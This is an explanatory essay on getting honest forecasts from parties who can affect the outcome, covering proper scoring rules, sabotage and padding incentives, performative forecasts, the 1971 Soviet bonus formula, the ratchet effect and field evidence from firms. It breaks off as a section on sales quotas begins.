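# Getting honest forecasts from parties who can influence the outcome

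## Why scoring forecasts fails when the forecaster can act

Companies, governments and regulators often need forecasts from people who can affect the outcome. For example, a company might ask one of its software teams how likely a project is to finish on time. The team knows the code, the bugs and its own plans better than anyone else, but it also decides how hard to work before the deadline. Soviet planners had the same problem with factory managers, and utility regulators have it with the companies whose costs they approve. Regulators now also have it with AI developers when they ask how soon a model will reach some dangerous capability.

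In the software case, the company is the *principal*, the party that wants the forecast and designs the rewards. The team is the *reporter*, the party that gives the forecast and can affect the outcome. The team's *private information* is what it knows about the likely finishing date that the company does not. The company also faces *moral hazard*, meaning that it cannot see how hard the team works or what the team leaves undone, so it cannot base rewards directly on either.

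Most theory treats effort and forecasting separately. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) points out that contract theory studies how to get effort from a worker who makes no forecast, while forecasting theory studies how to get a good forecast from someone who cannot influence the event. Real projects involve both problems. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) models a contractor who can shirk and a sponsor who cannot observe setbacks and must rely on the contractor's reports of them. When a milestone slips, the sponsor cannot tell whether the contractor had bad luck or shirked and blamed bad luck.

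### Paying for an honest probability

The standard tool for getting honest forecasts is a *proper scoring rule*: a payment, based on the forecast and the outcome, that is highest on average for an honest forecast, provided the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. The best-known example is the quadratic score, a version of the Brier score from weather forecasting:

score = 1 − (o − q)²

Here q is the forecast probability that the project finishes on time, and o is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the team privately believes the probability is p. With probability p it will earn 1 − (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it will earn 1 − q². Multiplying out gives

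expected score = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The team chooses q, which appears only in the last term, the penalty for misreporting. That penalty is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the team does best by reporting honestly. The middle term, p(1 − p), measures how uncertain the event is. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected penalty in the same way, into a bias (the last term) and a variance (the middle term). The variance will cause the problem once the team can influence the event.

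For a team that believes 0.6, the numbers look like this:

| What the team does | Forecast | Score if on time | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Exaggerates | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Sits on the fence | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sinks the project and forecasts failure | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |

Even without the bottom row, the proof relies on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the team is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average payment. Reporting 50% lowers that average by just 0.01 and removes all the risk, so a cautious team may well prefer it. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) treats this as a real failure of the quadratic rule and describes one known way around it, which is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. The second assumption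 is that the team has a single number in mind. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, note that a forecaster may honestly think only that the chance is between 50% and 70%, and the classical rules don't allow that answer.

Both of these problems are fixable and minor compared with the assumption that p stays the same whatever q the team picks. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper on scoring rules, which Boeken and colleagues quote: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event".

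### What the team can do instead

If the team can influence the outcome, it can forecast 0, make sure the project misses its deadline, and score 1, compared with an average of 0.76 for honest work. It could also score 1 by forecasting 1 and making sure the project finishes on time, but guaranteeing success takes work and may be impossible, while almost any team can guarantee failure without effort. Since both strategies earn the same score, the team does better by sabotaging the project if guaranteeing success takes any effort at all.

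Given what the team plans to do, the saboteur's forecast of 0 is correct, and the scoring rule has elicited it as the theory predicts. But the company has lost a project that had a 60% chance of finishing on time.

Milder versions of the problem are probably more realistic. If a project's chance of success is p, a team that always reports honestly earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average. This is lowest, at 0.75, when p is 0.5, and rises towards 1 as p approaches 0 or 1. A team at 0.6 therefore has a small reason to improve its chances, but a team at 0.3 has a reason to let them worsen, because sliding to 0.1 raises its expected score from 0.79 to 0.91. The quadratic score thus rewards teams for neglecting troubled projects, where a principal most needs their effort.

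How much this matters depends on what else the team could lose. Suppose finishing on time also brings a bonus B, in the same units as the score. Honest work then earns 0.76 + 0.6B, which beats sabotage once B is above 0.4. Bacon and colleagues also assume that pay and promotion already encourage good work, and ask only that the forecasting reward not encourage the opposite. A company can make honest work the better choice by keeping the forecasting reward small, though that also shrinks the penalty for a careless or slanted forecast.

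The standard example of the sabotage problem comes from *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009), in which an employee predicts that a product will ship late and then helps to delay it. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) repeats another example from that paper, a betting market on terrorist attacks whose participants could carry one out. From 2009 onwards, researchers designed scoring rules that remove the reward for doing harm.

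### Three channels of influence

Wrecking a project is only one way a forecaster can move the outcome towards their forecast, and a safeguard against one method may not prevent another.

**Acting on the event** covers sabotage, slacking and also honest overtime. It is common in large companies, if finance chiefs are to be believed. Duke’s Fuqua School of Business' *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value* summarises a survey on how firms hit the earnings figures that investors expect. John Graham, one of the researchers, was surprised that executives admitted to taking real economic actions to get there rather than adjusting the accounts. An auditor who found the books in perfect order would have missed it. (Investors' expectations are not always the company's own forecast, so the fit with the software team is loose.)

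**Moving others by means of the forecast** needs no direct action at all. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability q of a run on a bank, after which readers decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example the actual chance of a run becomes

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

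Under this formula, three forecasts (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9) equal the chance of a run that they produce. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected quadratic score of 0.76, and either of the others scores 0.91, so a forecaster who cares only about the score prefers to push the bank towards safety or ruin. But a forecast of 1 has the highest expected score. It raises the chance of a run to 0.946, which is also its expected score. The forecaster therefore does best by overstating the danger, which brings most of it about. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the forecast with the highest expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen. A forecast whose publication changes the chance of the event it describes is a *performative forecast*, and it can also defeat itself. For example, a warning of rising Covid-19 cases can lead a government to impose distancing that keeps cases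 down.

**Controlling how the outcome is measured** changes the record of the event without changing the event itself. The software team might declare the project finished when the program barely runs. In the model used by Bacon and colleagues, a worker cannot report an unfinished task as complete, but can hold back finished work and pretend it is still under way. Company accounts leave more room for judgement. Kasznik studied managers who publish forecasts of their own annual earnings. He hypothesised that they make accounting choices that raise reported income when earnings would otherwise fall short of the forecast, and lower it when earnings would overshoot. He suggests they do this because they fear lawsuits and losing a reputation for accuracy. If he is right about the motive, rewarding accurate forecasts would make the accounts worse.

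### A stake in the decision

Some forecasters have no power over the outcome but still distort their answers to influence a decision that depends on the forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) describes a company whose head of strategy asks a division head to estimate demand for a new product, and will fund development if the forecast is high enough. The division head gains influence if the product is funded, so she has a reason to exaggerate demand even if she does nothing to affect what customers buy.

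In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) give the example of a climate scientist with ties to construction firms, who overstates the risk of a storm so that a city will build flood barriers. The scientist has a stake in the city's decision but can't affect the storm. Wüthrich and colleagues call a forecaster's influence over the event a problem "orthogonal" to a stake in the decision, and the two problems do have different remedies. For a stake in the decision, Boutilier shows that a principal can get an honest forecast by compensating the expert for what she gives up, but only if the principal knows exactly what she stands to gain, which it usually doesn't. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that when experts have stakes of this kind and the decision depends on their forecasts, no finite budget can rule out manipulation.

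The boundary is less clear when the forecast influences the principal's own decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) considers a forecaster who has no stake in the decision and is paid only for accuracy. This forecaster gains by steering the principal towards the action with the most predictable result. This is a case of moving others by means of the forecast, because the motive comes from the scoring rule and would vanish without it. A real software team may have both problems at once, for instance if it controls its finishing date and also hopes that an optimistic forecast will save its budget.

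### Why accuracy does not prove honesty

A long record of good scores is decent evidence that a weather forecaster is honest and skilled, but it is evidence of very little when the reporter controls the outcome. Suppose the software team expects to need ten weeks, asks for fifteen, and delivers in week fifteen. Its forecast was exactly right, but a team that honestly needed fifteen weeks for a harder project would have the same record. The five-week gap between what the first team expects to achieve and the easier target it asks for is *slack*, and neither the forecast nor the outcome reveals it.

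Bacon and colleagues show how two pay rules that each seem reasonable can together produce this. A worker tells a manager how long a task will take, the manager forecasts a completion time, and the worker then does the task. The manager loses points according to the square of the forecast error. The worker earns twice the forecast time minus the actual time, so for any given forecast, finishing sooner pays more. But if the task should take ten weeks, the pair can agree to forecast fifteen, and the worker can slow down to finish in exactly fifteen. The worker's score rises from 10 to 15 and the manager's error drops to zero, while the company waits five extra weeks for the work.

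Airlines provide evidence on a much larger scale. A posted flight time is a forecast by the airline that operates the flight, and the US Department of Transportation counts a flight as on time if it arrives within 15 minutes of schedule. Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem (2018), in *Where did the time go?*, examined about 43 million US domestic flights from 1997 to 2017, on routes that the same airlines served throughout. They found that posted durations rose by 8.1% while time in the air hardly changed. Using a model of how airlines set their schedules, they attribute more than 45% of the rise to airlines padding the schedule to improve their on-time record, and a roughly equal share to longer times on the ground.

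Padding the schedules made flights arrive late less often. According to a New York Times analysis in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *It’s not your imagination. Airlines are padding flight times* (2024), the average trip from Kennedy Airport in New York to Los Angeles takes 18 minutes longer than in 1995, but the schedule allows 23 minutes more. The share of flights arriving late has fallen from 51% to 37%. Estimates of padding vary widely. Roytburg (2025), in *Harvard researcher unearths data airlines don’t want you to notice*, reports 20 minutes per flight, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' route averages for 2017, posted times were only about five minutes longer than actual times. Some of the difference is probably because some people in the industry measure padding from the fastest possible flight, while Zhang and colleagues measure it from the average one.

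Researchers could catch the airlines because the government has departure, take-off, landing and arrival times for millions of flights over the same distances. But Zhang and colleagues treat the longer ground times as a separate cause, and we can't tell from their breakdown whether generous schedules allowed work on the ground to slow down. For a one-off software project, nobody has even this much data for comparison.

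### What a principal may want

The company in the opening example wants a truthful forecast, hard work and no sabotage, all at low cost. Each simple payment scheme fails on at least one of these. A flat fee costs little and gives the team no reason to sabotage anything, but also no reason to work or to think about its forecast. A bonus for meeting a fixed deadline encourages work, but the forecast doesn't affect the team's pay, so the team has no incentive to make it truthful. If the company lets the team name its own deadline, the team can earn the bonus by choosing a late one that it can easily meet.

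All proper scoring rules make it best for forecasters to report what they believe, but they differ in how strongly they encourage effort to find out more, such as the week of testing a team might need to learn whether its chance of success is 0.4 or 0.8. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) compares the rules on this point. Shi and colleagues also found that with *n* forecasters, a principal may have to pay up to *n* times more to prevent sabotage.

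McCarthy later considered the case his 1956 assumption had excluded. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) conjectured that when an outcome depends entirely on one contractor, the only way to motivate him fully is to sell him the business. He would then bear the whole cost of failure, so sabotage would be pointless. McCarthy noted that the contractor may not be able to afford the business. He also suspected that society often works better than such theories predict because people want to do what others expect of them, and that a contractor doesn't usually do a sloppy last job just because he is about to retire.

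## Soviet production plans and the ratchet effect, 1930s to 1980s

Soviet planners faced this problem across a whole economy. From the 1930s they gave each factory a yearly output target and paid its manager a bonus for reaching it. To set a sensible target they needed to know how much the factory could make, but the manager knew this best, and his bonus depended on the answer. A manager who expected to make 100 tonnes had reason to tell the planners 90, because ten tonnes of slack made the bonus safe.

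Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, explains that managers understated what they could produce while planners were deciding on a target. Once the target was set, managers avoided beating it by a wide margin, because planners tended to base next year's target on this year's result. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, in which a party hides its performance or information because good results now bring harder targets or stricter rules later. Weitzman adds that an impossibly high target could be just as harmful, since managers with no hope of reaching it might deliberately fall far short to get a lower one next time.

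Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, credits the economists Joseph Berliner (in 1954) and Abram Bergson (in 1976) with noting that Soviet planners raised a factory's target whenever the factory met it. Berliner drew on interviews with people who had worked in the system and later left the Soviet Union. They could describe the practice but could not measure how much it reduced output.

Workers in capitalist firms also held back output. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, quote a worker from a 1931 book by Mathewson. The worker had learned that bosses expect more from anyone who shows they can do more, and said the only protection was "never to work at anything like full capacity".

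Weitzman argues that planners needed targets to coordinate production, which is why they did not simply pay factories for each tonne produced. If a tractor factory expects 100 tonnes of steel and gets 80, its production line stops, and if it gets 120, it may have no use for the other 20. Planners therefore had to know in advance roughly what each factory would make.

### The bonus formula of 1971

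In 1965 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, announced reforms that gave more weight to profits and replaced output targets with sales targets. Domar (1972), in *On the Optimal Compensation of a Socialist Manager*, suspected that economic theory had little to do with them. A further reform, which began in 1971, was more sophisticated. It made the bonus depend on how ambitious a target the manager volunteered, as well as on whether the factory reached it. In Weitzman's model, the procedure has three stages:

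1. The planners set a tentative target, T₀, and a bonus, B₀, for meeting it. They also announce three rates, α, β and γ.
2. The manager chooses a target, T, which may be higher or lower than T₀. The planned bonus changes by β for each unit of difference.
3. The factory produces an amount y. The planners add α for each unit above the manager's target, or deduct γ for each unit below it.

The final bonus is therefore

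B₀ + β(T − T₀) + α(y − T) if the factory reaches its target

B₀ + β(T − T₀) − γ(T − y) if it falls short

The formula works only if 0 < α < β < γ. A promised unit then earns more than one produced beyond the promise, but failing to deliver a promised unit loses more than promising it earned.

Suppose the rates are 1, 2 and 4, and the planners offer a bonus of 100 roubles for a tentative target of 90 tonnes. The manager knows the factory will make exactly 100 tonnes. The table compares the new formula with an older style of bonus, which pays 100 roubles for meeting whatever target the planners set and uses the same rates for overshooting and falling short.

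| Target | Older bonus | New bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 110 | 110 |
| 100 | 100 | 120 |
| 110 | 60 | 100 |

The manager wants the lowest target the planners will accept under the older bonus, but the best choice under the new one is the true figure of 100.

Usually the manager will be unsure how much the factory can make. To find the best target in that case, consider raising T by one small unit. The planned bonus rises by β whatever happens. If output reaches the target anyway, the manager has one unit less of overfulfilment and loses α, for a net gain of β − α. If output falls short, the shortfall is one unit larger and costs γ, for a net loss of γ − β. Writing F for the chance of falling short, a higher target pays as long as

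(1 − F)(β − α) > F(γ − β)

Raising the target also raises F, so the manager should keep going until the two sides are equal. Solving for F gives

F = (β − α)/(γ − α)

With rates of 1, 2 and 4, F is (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or one third. If output is equally likely to land anywhere between 80 and 120 tonnes, the best target is a third of the way up that range, or about 93.3 tonnes. With a tentative target of 90, a manager who picks this target earns 106.7 roubles on average, compared with 100 for a target of 80 and 96.3 for a target of 110. The tentative target doesn't affect the choice, because it changes the bonus by the same amount whichever target the manager picks.

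### What the planners learned from a target

The formula is a proper scoring rule, but the honest answer is a quantile, a level that output has a given chance of falling below. In the example, the planners learn that the factory has a one-in-three chance of producing less than 93.3. If they took that figure as the expected output, they would underestimate it, because the average is 100. A different factory, with output equally likely to land anywhere between 90 and 100, would also choose 93.3, though its average is 95, so the planners can't use the targets to distinguish the two factories.

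*The U.S. Versus the Soviet Incentive Models* (Hildebrandt, 1976) showed that this is a standard formula from inventory theory. A shop deciding how much stock to order weighs the cost of unsold goods against the cost of running out. For the manager, promising a unit too many costs γ − β, and promising one too few costs β − α.

By changing the rates, planners could choose which quantile to ask for. Soviet standards required γ to be at least 30% above β, and α at least 30% below it. If both gaps are exactly 30%, the manager chooses the median, a target with an even chance of being too high. Such targets are a poor basis for coordination. If a product needs parts from three factories whose results are independent, all three will reach their targets only one time in eight. Weitzman recommended setting the rates according to the real value of promised output, the value of unexpected output and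 the cost of a shortage. The penalty for falling short would then be high for raw materials and basic components, where one shortage causes others. He found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed what the rates should be.

The manager's attitude to risk and capacity for extra effort also affect the target. Weitzman showed that a cautious manager will pick a lower target than the formula gives, and planners who don't know how cautious the manager is can't correct for it. Extra effort can raise the target. Suppose the manager can make up a shortfall by working harder, and minds the extra work as much as losing 3 roubles per tonne. The penalty is 4 roubles per tonne, so the manager will always make up the shortfall. The manager therefore uses 3 instead of 4 in the formula when choosing a target, which gives F = (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. The target rises to 100 tonnes and the factory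 always reaches it.

Under this formula, unlike the quadratic score in the software example, a manager can't gain by cutting output to match a low forecast, because each extra tonne earns at least α.

However, the formula has a weakness in its first stage, when the planners set the tentative target. Each tonne cut from that target earns the manager β, or 2 roubles in the example, whatever happens later. If the planners ask the manager for advice before setting it, the manager again has a reason to understate capacity. In Weitzman's model, the planners set the target from their own knowledge, but much of what real planners knew about a factory came from its past results, which the manager could influence.

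### How far the reform went

The reform was compulsory for every enterprise, but they switched over gradually during the Ninth Five-Year Plan, which began in 1971. Reports of new conversions were still appearing when Weitzman wrote. He explains that y could stand for the value of output, the rate of profit or labour productivity, depending on the enterprise. The bonus went into a fund that paid workers as well as managers and had other uses.

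Weitzman cites reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding the procedure, and that planners were sometimes unsure how strictly to apply it when something unexpected happened. In principle, planners fixed every year's numbers at the start of the five-year plan, but the instructions vaguely allowed them to reassign targets in extraordinary situations. Soviet authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises. If they did so systematically under this procedure, a manager who volunteered an ambitious target would lose much of the reward.

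Weitzman called the scheme "a clever innovation" but thought it was too early to judge. He gave no figures on whether managers' targets became more truthful. He also suggested that large capitalist firms could use a version of the scheme. Within two years, Jacob Gonik described a similar one for IBM's sales staff in Brazil.

### When this year's result becomes next year's target

Weitzman left the ratchet effect out of his calculations, which assume that managers care only about the current period. He thought the reform greatly reduced the problem, because fixing targets for five years delayed the punishment for good results, but he accepted that the problem remained.

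Suppose a factory can reliably make 120 tonnes a year. The rates are again 1, 2 and 4. In the first year, the planners set a tentative target of 100 tonnes, worth a bonus of 100 roubles. In the second year, they use the first year's output as the tentative target. The manager can either promise and produce 120 tonnes in both years or hide 20 tonnes of capacity in the first year.

| Manager's plan | Year 1 output | Year 1 bonus | Year 2 tentative target | Year 2 output | Year 2 bonus | Total bonus |
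|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest in both years | 120 | 140 | 120 | 120 | 100 | 240 |
| Hides 20 tonnes in year 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 240 |

The bonuses add up to the same amount, but the manager who hides capacity does less work. The problem gets worse over more years. If the manager keeps every promise, each year's bonus is 100 plus twice the increase in output over the previous year, so total bonuses depend only on the final year's output. Over ten years, a manager whose factory makes 120 tonnes every year earns 1,040 roubles, and so does one whose factory makes 100 tonnes for nine years and 120 in the tenth.

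Exceeding the promised target leaves the manager worse off than that, since each extra tonne earns 1 rouble this year and costs 2 the next. The manager therefore has a reason to promise too little and then deliver no more than promised.

Weitzman returned to the subject in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980). In a model of this kind, a worker earns b for each unit above target, and the planner raises the next target by a fraction λ of any overfulfilment. One extra unit today earns b, but it raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. Adding up these losses at an interest rate r gives bλ/(r + λ), so the worker keeps only

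b × r/(r + λ)

If the planner raises targets by half of any overfulfilment and the interest rate is 10%, a bonus of 6 roubles per tonne has the same effect on effort as a bonus of 1 rouble per tonne would without a ratchet. The planner could make up for this by paying six times as much per tonne, but the manager would then bear six times the risk from bad luck.

In *Design of Incentive Schemes and the New Soviet Incentive Model* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström examined whether the reformed scheme was well designed. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole report in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983) that he showed the scheme's revision procedures generally do better than fixed targets. They object that his result, like Weitzman's 1980 model, assumes that the planner commits in advance to a given scheme. They argue that real planners usually make no such commitment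 and change the terms once they have seen the results.

### A planner who cannot promise to forget

Freixas and colleagues model a planner that is free to use whatever it learns. A factory is either efficient or inefficient, and only the factory knows which. In each of two periods, the planner offers a fixed sum plus a rate per unit of output, and the factory chooses how much to make. Before the second period, the planner updates its beliefs about the factory and revises its offer.

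In a single period, the planner does best to pay less per unit than the output is worth to it (after allowing for the cost of raising the money), because a high rate gives large profits to efficient factories. An efficient factory makes more profit when the planner thinks it is probably inefficient, so if there is a second period, the factory has a reason to produce less in the first to keep the planner unsure whether it is efficient.

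As a simplified example, suppose the planner needs at least 100 tonnes in each of two years, whatever the factory's costs. An efficient factory spends effort worth 0.6 roubles on each tonne, and an inefficient one spends effort worth 1 rouble. The planner can't tell which kind it has, so it pays 100 roubles for 100 tonnes, just enough to keep an inefficient factory working. An efficient factory gains 40 roubles a year, or 80 over the two years, as long as it hides its costs. If it reveals them in the first year, the planner will pay only 60 roubles in the second, and the factory will gain nothing that year.

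To learn the truth in the first year, the planner has to offer an efficient factory a deal that leaves it with at least 80 roubles. Paying 140 roubles for 100 tonnes would do that, but an inefficient factory would also accept, keep 40 roubles, and turn down the low offer in the second year. The planner needs a deal that attracts only an efficient factory, such as 200 roubles for 200 tonnes. An efficient factory keeps 80 roubles from this and an inefficient one keeps nothing, so the inefficient factory may as well stick to 100 tonnes for 100 roubles. Offering these two deals together is a simple menu of contracts, which utility regulators later used. The planner has to double its first-year order to learn the factory's costs, so if it has no use for the extra steel, it may do better to go without this information for a year.

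In the full model, Freixas and colleagues find that the factory sometimes hides its information and sometimes reveals it under the planner's best scheme. Even when the factory reveals its information, the planner may have had to offer a higher rate per unit in the first period than would be optimal if there were no second period. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, reach a more pessimistic result in a related model of a principal who can't commit. They find that no first-period scheme gets all types of agent to reveal themselves fully.

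These models assume that the reporter anticipates how the principal will behave and plans around it. The evidence on whether real managers and workers do this varies a lot.

### Do people really hold back?

Some of the earliest experimental evidence comes from China, where researchers could still recruit people with experience of central planning. In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) had Chinese students and managers play a game between a firm and a planner. The firm knew whether it was efficient and chose an output. The planner saw only the output before deciding how tough a target to set. In theory, efficient firms should produce the same low output as inefficient ones so that the planner can't tell which firms are efficient.

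Players moved towards this outcome, but only gradually and never completely. Multiplying the payments by five made them play more strategically from the start. Cooper and colleagues described the game in some sessions as an interaction between planners and managers, and in others did not mention these roles. The realistic description led the managers to hide more, but made little difference to the students. This suggests that the managers recognised the situation from work, which makes it more believable that they had behaved like this in real factories.

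Shearer, working partly with Bellemare, ran experiments with workers paid per tree planted. In one version, the employer told workers it would raise the rate per tree if average productivity over a few days fell below a benchmark. In another, the rate started above its normal level, and the employer said it would cut the rate if earnings were too high. According to Bojilov and colleagues, who review these experiments, workers reduced their effort by around 20%. That is a large response, but the employer had told workers how working hard would affect their pay rate, whereas Soviet managers had to infer the link from what planners had done before.

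A field experiment at CCU, Chile's largest drinks company, tested what happens when workers have to make that inference. Brahm and Poblete, in *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm*, studied 53 salespeople in four regions, whose supervisors set their monthly sales goals. They first used 25 months of records to estimate how much each supervisor raised goals after salespeople beat them. The estimated increases ranged from 13% to 100% of the sales above the goal and averaged 60%.

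Then, for two months in 2013, the researchers had head office change the regional goals for wine and spirits. In August, a randomly chosen group of regions had the wine goal raised by 15% and the spirits goal lowered by 15%, while the other regions had the opposite changes. The two groups swapped in September. The salespeople didn't know they were in an experiment. Their pay depended on sales divided by the goal, so a lower spirits goal made each extra bottle of spirits worth more to them. A salesperson who ignored the future should then have sold more spirits and less wine.

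On average, the changes had no effect, but this doesn't show that the staff didn't care about money, because salespeople reacted in opposite ways depending on how much their supervisor ratcheted. Brahm and Poblete estimate that under a supervisor who never ratcheted, a 10% rise in the wine goal relative to the spirits goal would lower relative wine sales by 10.4%. Under a supervisor who ratcheted fully, the same rise would increase them by 7.3%, because salespeople would follow the goals and avoid beating them.

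The result is tentative because only nine supervisors took part and the researchers couldn't randomly assign how strongly each one ratcheted. When they allowed for salespeople under the same supervisor behaving alike, the p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.14, so the difference was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

A later reorganisation of the same company provided a larger test. In August 2016, CCU moved its beer and soft drink salesforces in the big cities into a central sales division, which set goals by a formula and left supervisors no discretion. The new goal for each product was the sum of 25% of the previous month's sales, 15% of sales two months back, 10% of sales three months back and 50% of sales in the same month a year earlier. The percentages add up to 100, so selling one extra case still added one case to a salesperson's later goals, spread over the following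 year. The ratchet remained, but it was now the same for everyone. It therefore weakened for salespeople whose supervisors had ratcheted heavily and strengthened for those whose supervisors had been lenient.

Bojilov and colleagues compared how these groups' sales changed and estimated that reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19%. Going from no ratcheting to some did about twice as much damage as going from an average amount to a high one, so a principal that only softens the ratchet may gain less than it hopes. They estimate that removing ratcheting altogether would raise sales by 34–39%, but treat this as an upper limit because the company would have to promise never to use past sales to set goals.

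This is the best measurement of the losses a ratchet can cause, but it comes from a single company and assumes that the groups did not differ in some other way that mattered after the merger. The researchers tried to rule out such a difference by controlling for other changes and running a check on sales units that had been in the central division all along.

Salespeople sold less per day as they neared and passed their monthly goals. Compared with days when a salesperson had reached less than 80% of the goal, sales were 8.3% lower between 80% and 90% of the goal, 18.1% lower just after the salesperson had passed it, and 27% lower above 120%. The last figure is weak evidence of a ratchet, because the commission stopped rising at 125% of the goal and staff had little left to earn that month. The slowdown below 100% is harder to explain that way. The company's union also described the goal-setting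 system as a "brake on sales".

*Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) found almost none of this behaviour in two large warehouse experiments, in which the firm could use some workers' current speed to set their future target rates. Among 1,294 new workers, this reduced effort by 0.1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the second experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, the reduction was 1.0%. The researchers' model predicted that fully rational workers would cut their effort by at least 5.5%. The workers did respond to money, since effort had risen by 12.5% when the firm introduced bonuses with fixed target rates.

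This seems to be because most workers didn't notice the ratchet. In an online follow-up with the same workforce, 19% mentioned the ratchet when they described the best way to work under the complicated scheme, compared with 44% under a simplified version. Workers also held back more under the simplified scheme, about as much as the model predicted. Complexity helped the firm here, but a principal can't count on it when the reporter has experts and years of experience. Bojilov and colleagues suggest that the salespeople they studied responded more strongly partly because they'd had many years to learn how the company set goals.

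But people can also learn from experience that a principal won't punish success. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, analysed nine yearly surveys of senior managers and executives, from 2011 to 2019. Targets rose after good results, as in Soviet factories, but managers who had done well said their next target was easier to reach. If a manager's prospects improve by 10% and the target rises by only 5%, the new target is higher but less demanding. Many earlier studies showed only that targets follow performance, which doesn't prove that anyone loses by performing well. However, the surveys rely on managers' own judgement of how hard their targets are, and managers who have just had a good year may simply feel more confident.

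### Commitment, competition and job rotation

The obvious remedy is for the principal to promise not to use what it learns. The Soviet reform did this in part by fixing targets for five years. Suppose an extra promised tonne earns 2 roubles and the interest rate is 10%. If the planners match next year's tentative target to this year's output, the extra tonne costs the manager 2 roubles a year later, so he keeps only about 9% of its value. If they instead revise targets every five years, based on average output over the previous five, he keeps about 48% of the value of an extra tonne in the first year of the plan and 24% in the last. A longer commitment therefore reduces the incentive to hide capacity, but much of it remains.

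The manager's best strategy depends heavily on which years' results the planners use to set the next five-year plan. If they use only the final year, one extra tonne in that year earns 2 roubles but costs 2 roubles in each of the next five years. The manager therefore does best by showing the factory's full capacity for four years and hiding some of it in the fifth.

A promise also has to be believable, and keeping it can be expensive. If a planner discovered that a factory could make 120 tonnes, it would have to keep the target at 100 and go on paying generous bonuses while other factories went short. The vague Soviet provisions for reassigning targets gave managers a reason to doubt that the planner would keep doing this. Matejka and colleagues found that good performance was more clearly followed by easier targets where long-term commitments were more credible. That fits the theory, although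 their data can't show that the commitments caused the difference.

Domar proposed a more limited commitment for a scheme in which planners would adjust the weights on profits and sales in a manager's bonus as they learned more. He warned that a clever manager might sacrifice some bonus today to influence the next adjustment, so he suggested assuring managers that changing the weights would have little effect on the total size of their bonus. Planners could then keep learning, and managers would have less to fear from the adjustments.

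Competition can make a promise less necessary, because an employer that raises targets too aggressively will lose its best workers if they have somewhere else to go. Bojilov and colleagues report that a 2011 laboratory experiment by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval found that people restricted their output only when there was little competition in the market. Brahm and Poblete similarly found that supervisors at the Chilean company ratcheted more in cities where the company had a larger market share, and more for beer, where it had 79% of the market, than for its other products. The Chilean evidence is only suggestive because there were so few supervisors and cities.

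Soviet planners had little competition to draw on. Domar noted that industry in Eastern Europe was highly concentrated and that socialist planners strongly favoured large enterprises. This also made it harder to base a factory's target on the results of similar factories, which would have kept a manager's own output from raising the next target. Even with enough factories to compare, the managers could have agreed to hold back together. In a 2018 experiment, Cardella and Depew found that when an employer measured only a group's total output, members restricted it if they could talk to each other.

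Job rotation moves managers between factories, so that the manager who reveals a factory's capacity isn't there to face the harder target. In the two-year example, a manager who moves after the first year earns 140 roubles by being honest and 100 by hiding capacity. The Chilean salespeople provide some indirect evidence, because those in their first year behaved as if goals would never rise. About 60% of this group left each year, compared with 3% of longer-serving staff, so most had little reason to worry about future goals. Brahm and Poblete think that inexperience also played a part, since newcomers hadn't yet learned how their supervisors behaved.

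Rotating managers works only if the hidden capacity belongs to the factory, not to the manager. In the model used by Freixas and colleagues, a factory's productivity can reflect its managers' ability as well as its equipment. If the planners conclude that a manager is unusually able, they can set a harder target at the next factory too. Rotation also loses some of the knowledge the planners want, because a manager who arrived last month knows much less about what the machines can do. A manager who will be gone by next year can also raise output now by skipping maintenance, which leaves the successor with a higher target and worse machines.

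## Sales forecasts and company budgets since 1978

A company needs to know how much each sales territory will buy, both to plan production and to judge how hard its salespeople are working. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (Chen, 2005) explains that hard work in bad times may still bring few sales, so it makes sense to compare sales with a quota that reflects the territory's potential. But only the salesperson working there really knows that potential, and if her forecast becomes her quota, she has the same reason as a Soviet factory manager to understate it.

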